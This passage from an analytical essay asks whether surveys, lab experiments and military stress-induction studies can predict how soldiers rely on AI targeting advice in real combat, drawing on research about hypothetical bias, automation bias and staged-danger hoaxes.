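| Large (above 0.40) | 0.83 | 2.6% |

(The effects themselves are also on a correlation scale, from −1 to 1. Two pairs are missing from the count of changed directions because one effect in each was exactly zero.)

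These results are fairly encouraging for relative validity and discouraging for absolute validity. The field effect pointed the same way in 86% of cases, but the sizes often differed a lot. The average effect was 0.17 in both settings, and the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the typical difference was about as large as a typical effect.

The exceptions matter more for military AI than the average does. Industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, contributed a third of the pairs, and without it the correlation falls to 0.55. Mitchell also left out, as a possible outlier, one pair that compared people's reactions to imaginary and real groups. The two results were very different, and including them lowers the overall correlation to 0.64. One pair is weak evidence, but vignette studies also use imagined situations.

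The West Point effects are also small by Mitchell's standard. The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong AI advice is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.15, and the difference between advisers described as tested and untested is equivalent to about 0.08. That standard may be too harsh here, because low percentages always produce small correlations, even when one rate is double the other. Still, more than a fifth of small laboratory effects changed direction in the field. Mitchell also compared averages over many studies. A single experiment has more random error, so its result should be less dependable than the table suggests.

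It is unclear whether research on soldiers and AI belongs with the workplace studies that transferred well or the social ones that didn't. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests that workplace results transfer better because workplace researchers try to recreate field conditions in the laboratory, while social psychologists try to evoke the same feelings with different materials. The Israeli team's replica of a real targeting system looks more like the workplace approach, but a sceptic would reply that a soldier's choice depends on feelings the replica can't evoke. Mitchell's paper offers several other explanations for the difference, with no conclusion about which is right.

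Mitchell reports separate figures for some research topics, but not for combat or the use of automation. Human experimental psychology, which includes much of the research on perception and attention, contributed only five pairs. Mitchell advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting", and that work has barely begun for soldiers using AI.

### Why the error might have a known direction

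If real stakes always pushed people the same way, even a badly unrealistic study would be useful. Cadets followed 8.3% of the wrong advice they received. If stakes only made people warier of machines, that figure would be an upper limit, and an army could expect the same cadets to follow less wrong advice in war. If stakes only made people more deferential, it would be a lower limit.

Shereshevsky gives the main reason to expect soldiers to be wary of AI in war. Earlier research on algorithm aversion suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and the risks in targeting are extremely high. The Israeli experiment fits this pattern, since participants' preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. If the preference grows with the harm described, it may grow further when the harm is real.

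This last step is an extrapolation, and Shereshevsky doesn't claim to have shown it. Raising the number of deaths in a story is different from replacing the story with an actual strike. The participants were also weighing harm to other people, so we can't infer from their answers what they would have done if waiting for a second opinion had put their own lives at risk.

Many legal scholars instead expect soldiers to defer to AI. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, contrary to the common assumption that it merely helps people decide. They think it may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement, and they worry that cognitive bias, system error and speed will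 distort human oversight and accountability.

Speed is probably the best-supported part of this argument, because it depends more on arithmetic than on psychology. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If the same number of officers had to review them all, each target would get less than 1% of the attention it got before. Even officers who distrusted the system would have to either approve targets they had barely examined or leave most of them alone. Few experiments recreate this pressure, because participants usually see about a dozen cases and have no backlog.

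Fear and blame can also support the case for deference. A frightened person may quickly accept the first clear answer available, and the machine's answer is often already on the screen. But fear could also make soldiers trust only what they can see for themselves, and the prospect of an inquiry could push an officer towards the machine's advice or away from it.

Shereshevsky seems right to complain that legal scholars assume, without evidence, that soldiers will defer to AI. But their prediction could still be correct, and a survey in which nobody is in danger or short of time is poorly suited to refuting it.

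Both predictions may be right, but for different jobs. Shereshevsky's argument applies to an officer in a safe headquarters who has time to think about the civilians in a building. The argument for deference applies to someone with a queue of targets to get through, or a crew with a missile apparently coming towards them.

Danger might consistently make officers readier to fire without consistently raising or lowering their reliance on the machine. In the calculation about W and S, danger to one's own side lowers the threshold for firing, which makes an officer readier to act on a "hostile" label but also readier to ignore a "friendly" one. With the threshold at 20%, an officer who thinks a "friendly" label is 70% likely to be right should fire anyway, because the 30% chance of an enemy exceeds the threshold. An observer who saw only the "hostile" labels would conclude that danger makes people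 defer to machines, and one who saw only the "friendly" labels would conclude the opposite.

### The same numbers under each view

Suppose researchers find that officers follow 10% of wrong advice from an AI and 6% of wrong advice from human analysts. The table shows these rates in the study and in three hypothetical wartime cases. The last column is for an army that receives 2,000 recommendations from each source, where 100 of the AI's recommendations and 200 of the analysts' are wrong.

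| Setting | Wrong AI advice followed | Wrong human advice followed | Gap | Errors accepted (AI / human) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 10 / 12 |
| War adds 15 points to both | 25% | 21% | 4 points | 25 / 42 |
| War adds 15 points to the AI figure only | 25% | 6% | 19 points | 25 / 12 |
| War reverses the order | 6% | 10% | −4 points | 6 / 20 |

If war adds 15 percentage points to both figures, officers still follow wrong advice from the AI more often than wrong advice from a human, and the gap is still 4 points. But an army that used the study to predict what share of the AI's errors its officers would miss would expect 10% and get 25%. Officers in war would also be only 19% more likely to follow wrong advice from the AI than from a human, compared with 67% in the study.

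If only the AI figure rises, the order stays the same but the gap becomes almost five times as large. The study would still have relative validity, but it would have made a serious problem look minor. People who expect deference are worried about this, at least if fear and tempo affect reliance on machines more than reliance on colleagues.

If the order reverses in war, readers will have drawn the wrong conclusion from the study about which source officers follow too readily. Even a small change could reverse it. If real stakes made officers 5 points warier of the AI but didn't change how they treat human analysts, the figures would be 5% for the AI and 6% for the analysts. A change that affects only one source has to be larger than the original gap to reverse the order. This is one reason to expect large differences to keep their direction more often than small ones, as they did in Mitchell's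 data.

The last column shows that relative validity is not enough for choosing between two sources that make different numbers of mistakes. For that, an army needs to know the actual reliance rates. In the study, the army lets slightly fewer errors through with the AI, because the AI makes half as many as the analysts. If war raises only the rate of reliance on the AI, the order of the rates stays the same, but the analysts become the better choice, because 12 of their errors get through against 25 of the AI's. If war reverses the order, the AI is still the better choice.

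### The facts that divide them

Much of this disagreement depends on whether people choose differently when their choices take effect. If they mostly don't, sceptics lose their main premise, and survey percentages become more believable. If the difference is consistent, that supports those who expect study results to be off in a known direction, because researchers could correct for it. The sceptics' case would be strongest if the difference were large in some tasks, absent in others and hard to predict.

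Fear and fatigue are a separate issue because they could change how people use advice even when people care just as much about the outcome. It matters whether tired or frightened people follow machines more or less, but for comparisons it matters even more whether the change is similar for good and bad advice, for tested and untested systems, and for machines and human colleagues.

Pilots use the same kinds of equipment in simulators and in flight, so comparing their behaviour in the two is a more direct test of whether behaviour without real danger predicts behaviour with it. A close match would weaken the sceptics' case, though pilots in normal flight are seldom frightened. If the results fell in the same order but the rates differed, that would support those who trust comparisons.

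Finally, evidence could come from real operations. If officers had time to check a machine's output and still approved obvious errors, that would count against Shereshevsky's expectation of wariness. Cases in which crews under attack overruled a machine would count against the expectation that fear produces deference. To choose between these accounts, investigators would need to know how often each kind of case occurs, including cases no one thought worth investigating because an officer had rejected the machine's bad advice.

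## Do people choose differently when the consequences are real?

Economists and psychologists have spent decades comparing what people say they would choose with what they choose when the choice takes effect. They call the difference hypothetical bias. It can be large or absent, and its direction depends on the task. Almost none of this research closely resembles a soldier using AI in combat. The participants were safe, most were students or members of the public, and only a few of the experiments involved a machine's advice.

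### Gambles and prices

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both gambles, the chance of winning the higher prize rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, from 10% in the first to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would pick the safer gamble in the first four choices and the riskier one in the rest.

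When these small prizes were paid in cash, people picked the safer gamble about 5.2 times on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. Some people chose with the larger prizes only hypothetical, some with them paid in cash, and some did both.

| Size of prizes | Safer choices, imaginary prizes | Safer choices, real prizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
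| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious when they played for a bigger real prize, but hardly changed their choices when the bigger prize was imaginary. Of the 18 people who could win as much as $346.50, six refused the riskier gamble until the top prize was certain. The gap between choices for real and imaginary prizes also widened as the prizes grew. The groups playing for the largest prizes were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the results don't show how wide the gap would become if the stakes were far more serious than money.

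Most participants faced the imaginary prizes before the real ones, so the order could explain part of the difference. But some people saw only one version of the 20-fold prizes. Judging by the published averages, those who saw only imaginary prizes made about 5.3 safer choices and those who saw only real ones made about 6.3, which is roughly the same difference as before. Holt and Laury collected new data in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, and again only real increases in the prizes made people more cautious. However, other researchers have found little or no difference between paid and unpaid gambles.

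In Holt and Laury's data, people made about the same choices for small real prizes as for large imaginary ones. Paying a dollar or two for each correct answer to make an army survey more realistic might therefore reveal little about how people behave when much more is at stake.

The result is also hard to translate into a decision about firing, where neither option is clearly the safer one.

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments with no, low or high performance-based pay. The most common result was no change in average performance, though payment usually made performance less variable. Payment helped most often in judgment tasks where extra effort improves results. The review found no replicated study in which raising the payment alone eliminated irrational choices.

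Extra effort helps people catch a machine's mistakes more in some tasks than in others. A West Point cadet with a clear picture and a guide to wing shapes could do better by looking harder. The civilians in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues had only their memory to go on, so extra effort would have helped them much less. Real stakes should therefore reduce automation bias more when people have something to check the machine against.

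Camerer and Hogarth also found that payment reduces behaviour that makes a good impression, such as generosity. Officers who approve or refuse strikes in a study face no consequences for saying they would spare the civilians, so some of their restraint may be meant to impress the researcher.

Hypothetical bias is best documented in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, pooled 28 studies that used the same method to obtain stated and actual payments. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but some ratios were much higher. The bias tended to be smaller when people chose between options instead of naming a price. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 87 studies, estimates that stated payments are twice the actual ones.

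These surveys somewhat support the view that errors have a known direction, since people usually say they would pay more than they actually do. But the size of the error varies too much for a simple correction. Dividing every stated amount by 1.35 would work for a typical study but fail badly for the extreme ones.

### Money against another person's pain

None of those choices hurt anyone. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave participants £20 to keep or spend on sparing a stranger pain. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled an electric shock to the stranger, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. Participants met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves, then watched what they believed was live video of the stranger's hand. At the end, they could multiply their remaining money by a random number up to ten.

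In an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, 20 people who could keep money by inflicting real shocks on someone else kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The researchers also asked 88 people to predict how participants would behave, and 74% expected them to inflict less harm when the shocks were real, but participants inflicted more.

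The gap comes partly from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money and let the other person suffer. The published average and spread exactly match what would result if 24 of the 26 people gave up everything and two kept everything. In the laboratory, people could give up part of the money, and all of them kept some. Someone inclined to pay half couldn't say so on paper, so the comparison exaggerates how much real consequences changed people's behaviour.

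Three more groups made imaginary choices, and the more detail a group was given, the more money it kept. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept almost exactly as much as the people who thought both were real. With groups this small, a difference of about £3 could have gone undetected, but most of the £11 gap disappeared even though the consequences were still imaginary.

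If soldiers behave similarly, the Israeli team's replica of a targeting system should give much more realistic results than a written vignette, even though nobody dies in either. But this argument only goes so far, because participants could feel a sample shock and had a good idea of what £20 was worth, while an experiment can't give an officer a sample of what it is like to kill the wrong people.

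The stranger was working with the researchers, and the video showed shocks filmed earlier. Anyone who guessed this could keep the money without feeling guilty. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who doubted the set-up. The 15 people who most strongly believed it was real still kept £11.75, so disbelief probably explains little of the result.

### Harm without personal gain

Officers seldom profit personally from a strike, so a choice between two harms is closer to their situation. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. After 20 seconds, a painful shock would go to the five mice unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse.

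Of the 192 students who stood in front of the cages, 16% let the five mice get shocked, while 34% of another 83 who only read about the situation said they would. People were more willing to intervene when the consequences seemed real than when they only imagined them.

No mouse received a shock, and the students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% sure that none would. Bostyn and colleagues reply that only 12 people had been certain, that most felt very uncomfortable, and that excluding the sceptics did not change the results. The 55% may also be too high, because students gave their estimates during the session in which they learned that the shocks were fake. Still, pressing the button is easier for someone who half expects it to do nothing, and this could have produced the difference the experiment found.

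In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite their own earlier experiments, in which real consequences instead made people less willing to intervene. Participants decided whether to take charity meals from a smaller group of orphans so that a larger group would keep theirs. Among British participants, 80% chose to do this when the meals were real, compared with 91% in a hypothetical problem. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 49% and 73%.

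In a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) argue that the experiments are too different to compare. The orphans lived on another continent, would lose their meals weeks later, and would have had no extra meals without the experiment. The mice were in the room and about to be hurt. These differences may well explain the conflicting results, but they also make it harder to draw a general rule. If the direction of hypothetical bias depends on whether the victim is nearby, a survey may be wrong in one direction for a soldier at a checkpoint and in the other for an officer at a distant headquarters.

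Averages also can't show whether a person's answers predict what that person will do. In the mouse experiment, students' answers to ten written dilemmas did not detectably predict what they did in front of the cages. Bostyn and Roets later accepted that the experiment was too small to show that such answers predict imaginary choices better than real ones.

Bostyn's team then repeated the experiment with human recipients and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Two people were due to receive a painful but safe shock, and the participant could spare them by choosing a third person to receive it. Using real shocks largely removes the objection that the harm was fake, although the recipients had agreed to take part. The paper describes the link between people's earlier answers to written dilemmas and their real choices as moderate,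 while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. All 301 had answered hypothetical dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those answers helped to predict their new choices, but personality traits that had predicted the old answers mostly failed to predict the new choices. The stakes were low, as Dickinson acknowledges, and the people choosing kept their own dollar whatever they decided.

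Answers to written scenarios seem to predict later behaviour somewhat, but not well enough for an army to rely on them to pick out individual officers who will handle AI well.

In the experiment with human recipients, participants watched the shocks being delivered and then faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mainly to share out the pain. Ordinary vignette surveys miss this effect because they usually treat each case as separate, but an officer who regularly approves strikes will remember the last one. If a machine's recommendation has led to civilian deaths, the officer may treat the next recommendation very differently, even if the evidence for it is just as good.

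### A survey that matched real votes

Vignettes can predict real choices quite accurately under the right conditions. Some Swiss municipalities used to vote by secret ballot on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a leaflet with each applicant's country of origin, education and other details. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed invented applicants to a sample of the same population and compared their responses with the actual votes.

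The researchers tried several survey designs and measured how much each characteristic of an applicant raised or lowered support. The best design showed two applicants side by side. On average, its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

This is impressive, but the case was unusually favourable to the survey. The real voters also read short written profiles of strangers, so the survey copied their task almost perfectly. They voted in secret, so nobody would hold them to account, and they had time to think and were in no danger. The outcome mattered a great deal to the applicant but much less to the voter.

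Some military decisions share a few of these features. An officer at a headquarters may work from a written summary of a target, and a survey could show officers the same kind of summary, so there is reason to expect a careful survey to identify which characteristics of a target make approval more likely. But the officer may have to answer for the decision. The Swiss comparison provides no evidence about how that affects people, let alone about a crew with a minute to decide. It also measured what people valued in an applicant, not whether they believed a machine.

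### Advice from machines

In *The Extent of Algorithm Aversion in Decision-Making Situations with Varying Gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) had 143 people choose between a human specialist who was right 60% of the time and an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Some scenarios were serious, such as reading medical scans or driving a car, and others were trivial, such as choosing a recipe or forecasting the weather.

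About 51% of people chose the human in the serious scenarios, compared with about 29% in the trivial ones. The algorithm was better in every case, so people chose the worse adviser more often when the subject was serious. This resembles the Israeli finding that the preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

In both studies, however, the researchers only described serious consequences, and no patient depended on the choice of who read the scan. The research on money and pain gives reasons to doubt that a real patient would push people further in the same direction. Holt and Laury's participants barely reacted to larger imaginary prizes but reacted strongly to larger real ones. Most people who predicted the outcome of FeldmanHall's experiment got the direction wrong. People who choose a human doctor in a story may be expressing a view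 about who ought to make serious decisions, and they might give up that view if a relative needed the more accurate diagnosis.

The evidence on accountability is better, because researchers can hold participants to account. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some participants knew they would have to answer for their performance, and the researchers varied which part of it they would have to answer for.

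People who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, making fewer errors of omission and commission. This suggests that a survey with no accountability, like the one at West Point, could overstate how often the same people would follow a machine's mistakes if they expected to explain their decisions.

But the accountability in Skitka and colleagues' study was mild. Participants faced the minor embarrassment of explaining a score to a researcher, not a military inquiry that could end their careers. They were also accountable for being accurate, and soldiers may be accountable for something else. If a commander mainly complains that too few targets have been approved, the staff will feel pressure to accept what the machine proposes. The result supports making officers answer for their accuracy, but it doesn't mean that any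 fear of blame will make them more careful.

Studies that compare professionals' decisions at work with their decisions in a laboratory are rarer and more valuable. *The “Laboratory” Effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists read screening mammograms in the clinic and in a later laboratory study. Their decisions in the clinic determined whether a woman was called back for more tests, while their decisions in the laboratory affected nobody.

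On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. Extra care for real patients or the accountability of clinical work could explain both results. But the laboratory set also contained an unusually large share of difficult or abnormal cases, which can change how readily a radiologist calls someone back.

The radiologists were trained professionals doing their own job, so they resemble an experienced targeting officer more than any student does. If the comparison holds, a laboratory may make professionals look worse than they are. Gur and colleagues compared how well radiologists read images, so their study does not show how real patients affect radiologists' use of AI. Radiologists also work in quiet rooms and are not under fire.

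### Better checking or more rejection

The findings on gravity and accountability both suggest that people will follow fewer of a machine's mistakes when a decision matters more, but they have very different implications for how well people and machines will perform together. Accountability seems to make people check the machine more carefully, whereas describing a decision as grave seems to make them less willing to use the machine, even when it is better than the alternative.

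The earlier example of soldiers classifying 100 aircraft can illustrate the difference. Wrong advice contradicted 15 of their correct first answers, and right advice contradicted 20 of their wrong ones. Suppose that real stakes halve the number of times they give in to wrong advice. The effect on right advice depends on why this happens. (The figures for the last two rows are invented.)

| Case | Wrong advice followed (of 15) | Right advice rejected (of 20) | Final answers right (of 100) |
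| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 6 | 8 | 81 |
| Soldiers check more carefully | 3 | 4 | 88 |
| Soldiers become warier of the machine | 3 | 14 | 78 |

Careful checking produces seven more correct final answers about the aircraft, while general wariness produces three fewer. A study that counted only automation bias would show the same improvement in both cases. To learn how real stakes affect reliance, researchers therefore also have to count how often people reject good advice, though most discussion of AI in targeting is about people accepting bad advice.

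Real consequences have often changed choices by anything from nothing to a factor of about two. If the same were true of the West Point cadets, who followed 8.3% of the wrong AI advice in the survey, their rate under real consequences could be anywhere from about 4% to about 17%, even before allowing for fear or exhaustion. This range is only an illustration, since none of these experiments measured the same behaviour, but it shows how little an army could conclude from the survey figure alone. The uncertainty is about as large as the difference between the cadets and the civilians, whose rate was 18.2%.

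It is harder to predict how real consequences will change people's choices. Real money makes people more cautious in some gambles and lowers what they say they would pay in surveys about prices. When the harm was real, students were more willing to intervene if the victims were mice but less willing if they were orphans. The limited evidence on machine advice suggests less automation bias among people who are calm, have time to check the advice and expect to answer for their accuracy, but soldiers under attack may meet none of these conditions.

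Researchers cannot close the remaining gap by putting lives at stake, because no ethics board would approve an experiment in which a participant's mistake could kill someone. Bostyn and colleagues explain that they used mice because people would have to consent to being shocked, and a dilemma about sacrificing innocent victims changes if the victims have volunteered. When the team later used human recipients, it had to use safe shocks and willing participants.

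The radiology clinic comes closest to war, since a missed cancer can be fatal. But the death may come years later, the radiologist may never hear of it, and nobody in the clinic intends to kill. Gur and colleagues could study those decisions because radiologists were already making them and the hospital was keeping records. The Swiss votes could be studied for the same reason. Evidence about lethal decisions also has to come from places where people already make them.

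## How military research produces fear and exhaustion, and how close it comes to combat

Researchers can't put lives at stake, but they can deliberately frighten, strain or exhaust participants, which psychologists call stress induction. Armies have sponsored such studies for decades to find out what soldiers can still do in battle. Very few of these studies involve advice from a machine, so they bear on AI only indirectly. They are useful for learning which pressures of war a safe study can reproduce, and whether people whose hearts are racing in a study also decide as they would in real danger.

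### Making soldiers believe they were in danger

In the 1950s, the US Army hired researchers at George Washington University to study why some trained men failed to use their skills in battle. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes the team's first attempts to imitate combat, which frightened almost nobody. Soldiers marched 12 miles, slept little and defended a foxhole while TNT charges went off about 10 yards away. Others crossed rope bridges 60 feet up with live rounds passing overhead, and most of them said they felt excited and enjoyed it. The team then harassed one group for three days and nights, giving them little sleep and cold rations, while another group played cards in comfortable quarters. The two groups did not differ on performance tests, and the card players tended to be more upset. The researchers concluded that soldiers don't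 expect the army to expose them to real harm outside combat.

This is a reason to doubt that adding smoke and noise would make an exercise with AI realistic, since every visiting observer had thought the rope bridges looked convincing.

Berkun, Bialek and colleagues (1962) argued in *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* that research on fear has to make people believe a simulated threat is real, so they staged accidents. In one hoax, soldiers on a flight heard that the aircraft was in trouble and would have to crash-land in the sea. They then had to fill in an emergency form, which the researchers scored for how accurately the soldiers followed its instructions. Kubala and Warnick (1979) report in *A Review of Selected Literature on Stresses Affecting Soldiers in Combat* that these soldiers did worse on the form, and later remembered the emergency instructions less well, than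 men who flew without an emergency or stayed on the ground.

In another hoax, a soldier sat alone at a radio post in a canyon and reported passing aircraft. After about 25 minutes, he heard over the radio that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place, and explosives began to go off on the canyon side. His transmitter seemed to have failed and headquarters had lost his position, so a helicopter could rescue him only if he repaired the radio. Hidden wiring timed each step of the repair. Control groups did the same repair in the same terrain, but only to carry on with the exercise or to receive food and water.

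Three men in the artillery group said afterwards that they had realised the emergency was staged, and the researchers left them out of the results. Of the 29 others, ten fled the post, while none of the 40 men in the control groups did. (Kubala and Warnick put the number at eight.) Among the men who stayed, repair times varied more than in the control groups but were no longer on average. Similar hoaxes about a forest fire and a radiation accident did not detectably worsen performance.

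Fear therefore had its clearest effect on whether people abandoned their posts. Most experiments don't offer that choice, including surveys that ask cadets to identify aircraft.

The third hoax was meant to make a trainee think he had injured someone else. Alone in a bunker, he connected some wires and threw a switch, which set off five pounds of TNT in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom asked whether he had done the wiring right, then told him that a man was badly hurt and that he must telephone for an ambulance. The telephone didn't work, so he had to repair it. He later received messages that the military police would want to question him.

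Of the 28 men who went through this, seven said they had realised it was an experiment when they saw a questionnaire at the end. On average, the 28 took longer to start the repair and spent longer on both wiring tasks than men who thought they were taking a test. Many reread the instructions repeatedly. One couldn't get the screws out of a panel and never thought of using the screwdriver on the shelf beside him.

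Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people relied less blindly on an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy. The trainees in the bunker also expected to answer for their actions, yet they did worse at a simple task. Believing that the harm has already happened evidently affects people differently from knowing in advance that someone will check their work.

In Berkun's *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (1964), more experienced soldiers performed better than trainees under threat but worse than trainees without it. This matters for relative validity because a comparison made only in a safe setting would have ranked the two groups the wrong way round for performance under threat. However, the soldiers were repairing equipment or recalling a procedure, not judging a machine's advice.

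### What consent rules out

None of these men had agreed to take part in a study of fear. Berkun and colleagues thought they couldn't use volunteers because the method depended on surprise. Staff watched or listened throughout, medical help stood by, and a psychologist explained the deception as soon as it ended. Interviewers who saw the men again a week or two later found no lasting ill effects. But this follow-up was short and done by the people who had deceived the men, and it doesn't resolve the objection that the men never had a chance to refuse.

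Kubala and Warnick explain that by 1979, professional and US Army rules required researchers to tell participants a study's purpose and procedures, obtain their free consent and let them withdraw at any time. A man who thinks shells are falling around him can't withdraw. But if the researchers tell him the truth, he knows he is safe and may not be afraid.

Consent also affects who takes part. People who expect to find an experiment unbearable can decline, and others leave partway through, as many did in early studies of long confinement. Kubala and Warnick think that results from volunteers probably underestimate the effects of stress for this reason. The same problem applies to any study of how frightened soldiers use AI, because the soldiers most likely to panic may never appear in the data, even though an army at war couldn't let them leave on request.

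Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing soldiers on real missions. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* (2023) cites operational security and ethics boards' limits as reasons for using simulations instead.

### Captivity training

Armed forces already put some of their people through severe stress during training, and researchers can study them there. Survival schools teach personnel how to behave if an enemy captures them, then hold them in a mock prison camp, interrogate them and deprive them of food and sleep.

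Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, tested whether trainees could later recognise an interrogator. The 509 participants had spent more than 30 minutes face to face with the person, according to innovations-report's *Eyewitness memory poor in highly intense and stressful situations*. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025) reports that nearly seven in ten of those in the high-stress condition picked the wrong person, and that participants' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

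Stress doesn't explain all of those errors, since people often misidentify strangers they met in calm conditions. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (2004) combined 27 tests of identification and 36 of recall, and estimated that stress had an effect size of −0.31 on both, between what psychologists usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). *Correcting myths about stress and memory* (2023) disputes even this, concluding that stress while a memory forms can harm it, improve it or make no reliable difference, depending on conditions that researchers have yet to work out.

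The trainees' confidence was no guide to their accuracy. This is the more worrying result for a soldier using a decision-support system, because people need some sense of their own accuracy to know when to overrule a machine. But the trainees were recalling a face some time later, while a soldier judging the system's label for an object can usually see the object on the screen.

Captivity training is frightening, but the trainees know that it is a course and that it will end. In *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, trainees' levels of the stress hormone cortisol were well above normal after each of two interrogations, but by the last morning of captivity the levels were no different from usual for that time of day. The trainees may have got used to the camp, or they may have known that they were about to go home, a reassurance that real prisoners don't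 have.

In *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022) took cortisol samples from soldiers on a course lasting about 24 hours and gave them cognitive tests. Such measurements can show that a course is stressful, but showing that it is as stressful as capture would also require samples from people actually captured by an enemy.

### Days without sleep or enough food

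Exhaustion is much easier to reproduce than fear, because losing sleep makes people tired even when they are in no danger. *Utility of extracellular vesicles as a potential biological indicator of physiological resilience* describes a controlled five-day study, run with up to four participants at a time. For two days, participants ate half the calories they needed and slept only from 1 to 3 a.m. and from 5 to 7 a.m. They also ran a military obstacle course, marched with loads, fired simulated weapons and took cognitive tests.

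Field exercises can be harsher. *Effects of β‐alanine supplementation on physical performance, cognition, endocrine function, and inflammation* summarises one studied by Nindl and colleagues, in which soldiers slept about two hours a day for 72 hours and burned 4,500 calories a day while eating 1,600. It also describes a four-day operation studied by Lieberman and colleagues, after which soldiers had worse vigilance, reaction time and short-term memory. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* cites a 72-hour US Navy SEAL exercise in which vigilance fell by 37%.

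Those effects are large, but they come mostly from simple tests that require steady attention. *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000) argues that people can keep up their performance on complex, rule-based problems for a while because the problems interest them and they try harder. Lost sleep does more damage when something unexpected happens or a plan needs revising. A tired officer might therefore go through a targeting checklist correctly and still fail to reconsider when a new report contradicts the target file.

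Heat also affects some skills more than others, so a test of one skill is a poor guide to how the same person will do at another. In the studies that Kubala and Warnick reviewed, air temperatures of 100°F or more impaired mental work, especially mathematics, but temperatures up to 100°F did not impair monitoring or reaction times.

### Shocks, speeches and virtual battles

Laboratories often use the threat of an electric shock, which hurts but which participants can consent to. Bloom (1974), in *Validation of Suggestion-Induced Stress*, had college men try to keep a hand steady and gave them a painful shock in the left calf when they failed. Twenty of the men did this in two sessions, and their bodies generally reacted less in the second. The threat may therefore wear off in studies that need many trials from each person.

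A recent US Army version uses the shock in a shooting task. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), military personnel in virtual reality decided whether figures were friend or foe from camouflage patterns that were sometimes hard to see. They received a shock for errors in one condition and a harmless vibration in the other. Their heart rates were higher during the shooting decisions when they faced shocks, but their cortisol was not. The task resembles the West Point aircraft task but adds a penalty for mistakes, and it would be easy to add an AI recommendation. However, the shock hurts the person who made the mistake, while the worst harm from shooting a friend is to someone else.

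Biggs favours drills with painful, non-lethal ammunition, in which opponents can shoot back. Of all these methods, such drills probably come closest to the choice a soldier faces in a gunfight, but they are much less like the situation of an officer who approves strikes from a headquarters. Nearby danger can affect shooting. In a 1954 Army study that Kubala and Warnick describe, soldiers' rifle scores fell when explosives went off near them, although the noise may have contributed as much as fear.

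The Trier Social Stress Test, the standard way of producing social stress, may be a better match for the officer at headquarters. As *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* describes it, participants prepare a five-minute speech, deliver it to two or three people who keep their faces neutral, and then do five minutes of mental arithmetic. The test reliably produces a stress response, even with a virtual audience. Participants fear being judged, which is part of what an officer facing an inquiry fears, but they are not being judged over someone's death.

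Virtual reality is less dependable for simulating physical danger. Martens, Antley and colleagues (2019), in *It feels real*, sent men up the outside of a virtual tower in a lift and asked them to step off the platform. Researchers use virtual heights because they reliably cause stress. Schilder, Withagen and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the applicability of virtual battle space for stress management training*, compared a virtual height with two military combat scenarios in 20 participants. Neither combat scenario produced the expected stress response, though a study this small could have missed a weak one. Perhaps people fear a virtual drop even when they know they are standing on a floor, but fear virtual gunfire only if they think it could hit them. If so, better graphics won't make a simulated battle frightening.

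### Separating fear from everything else

Most of these methods apply several pressures at once.

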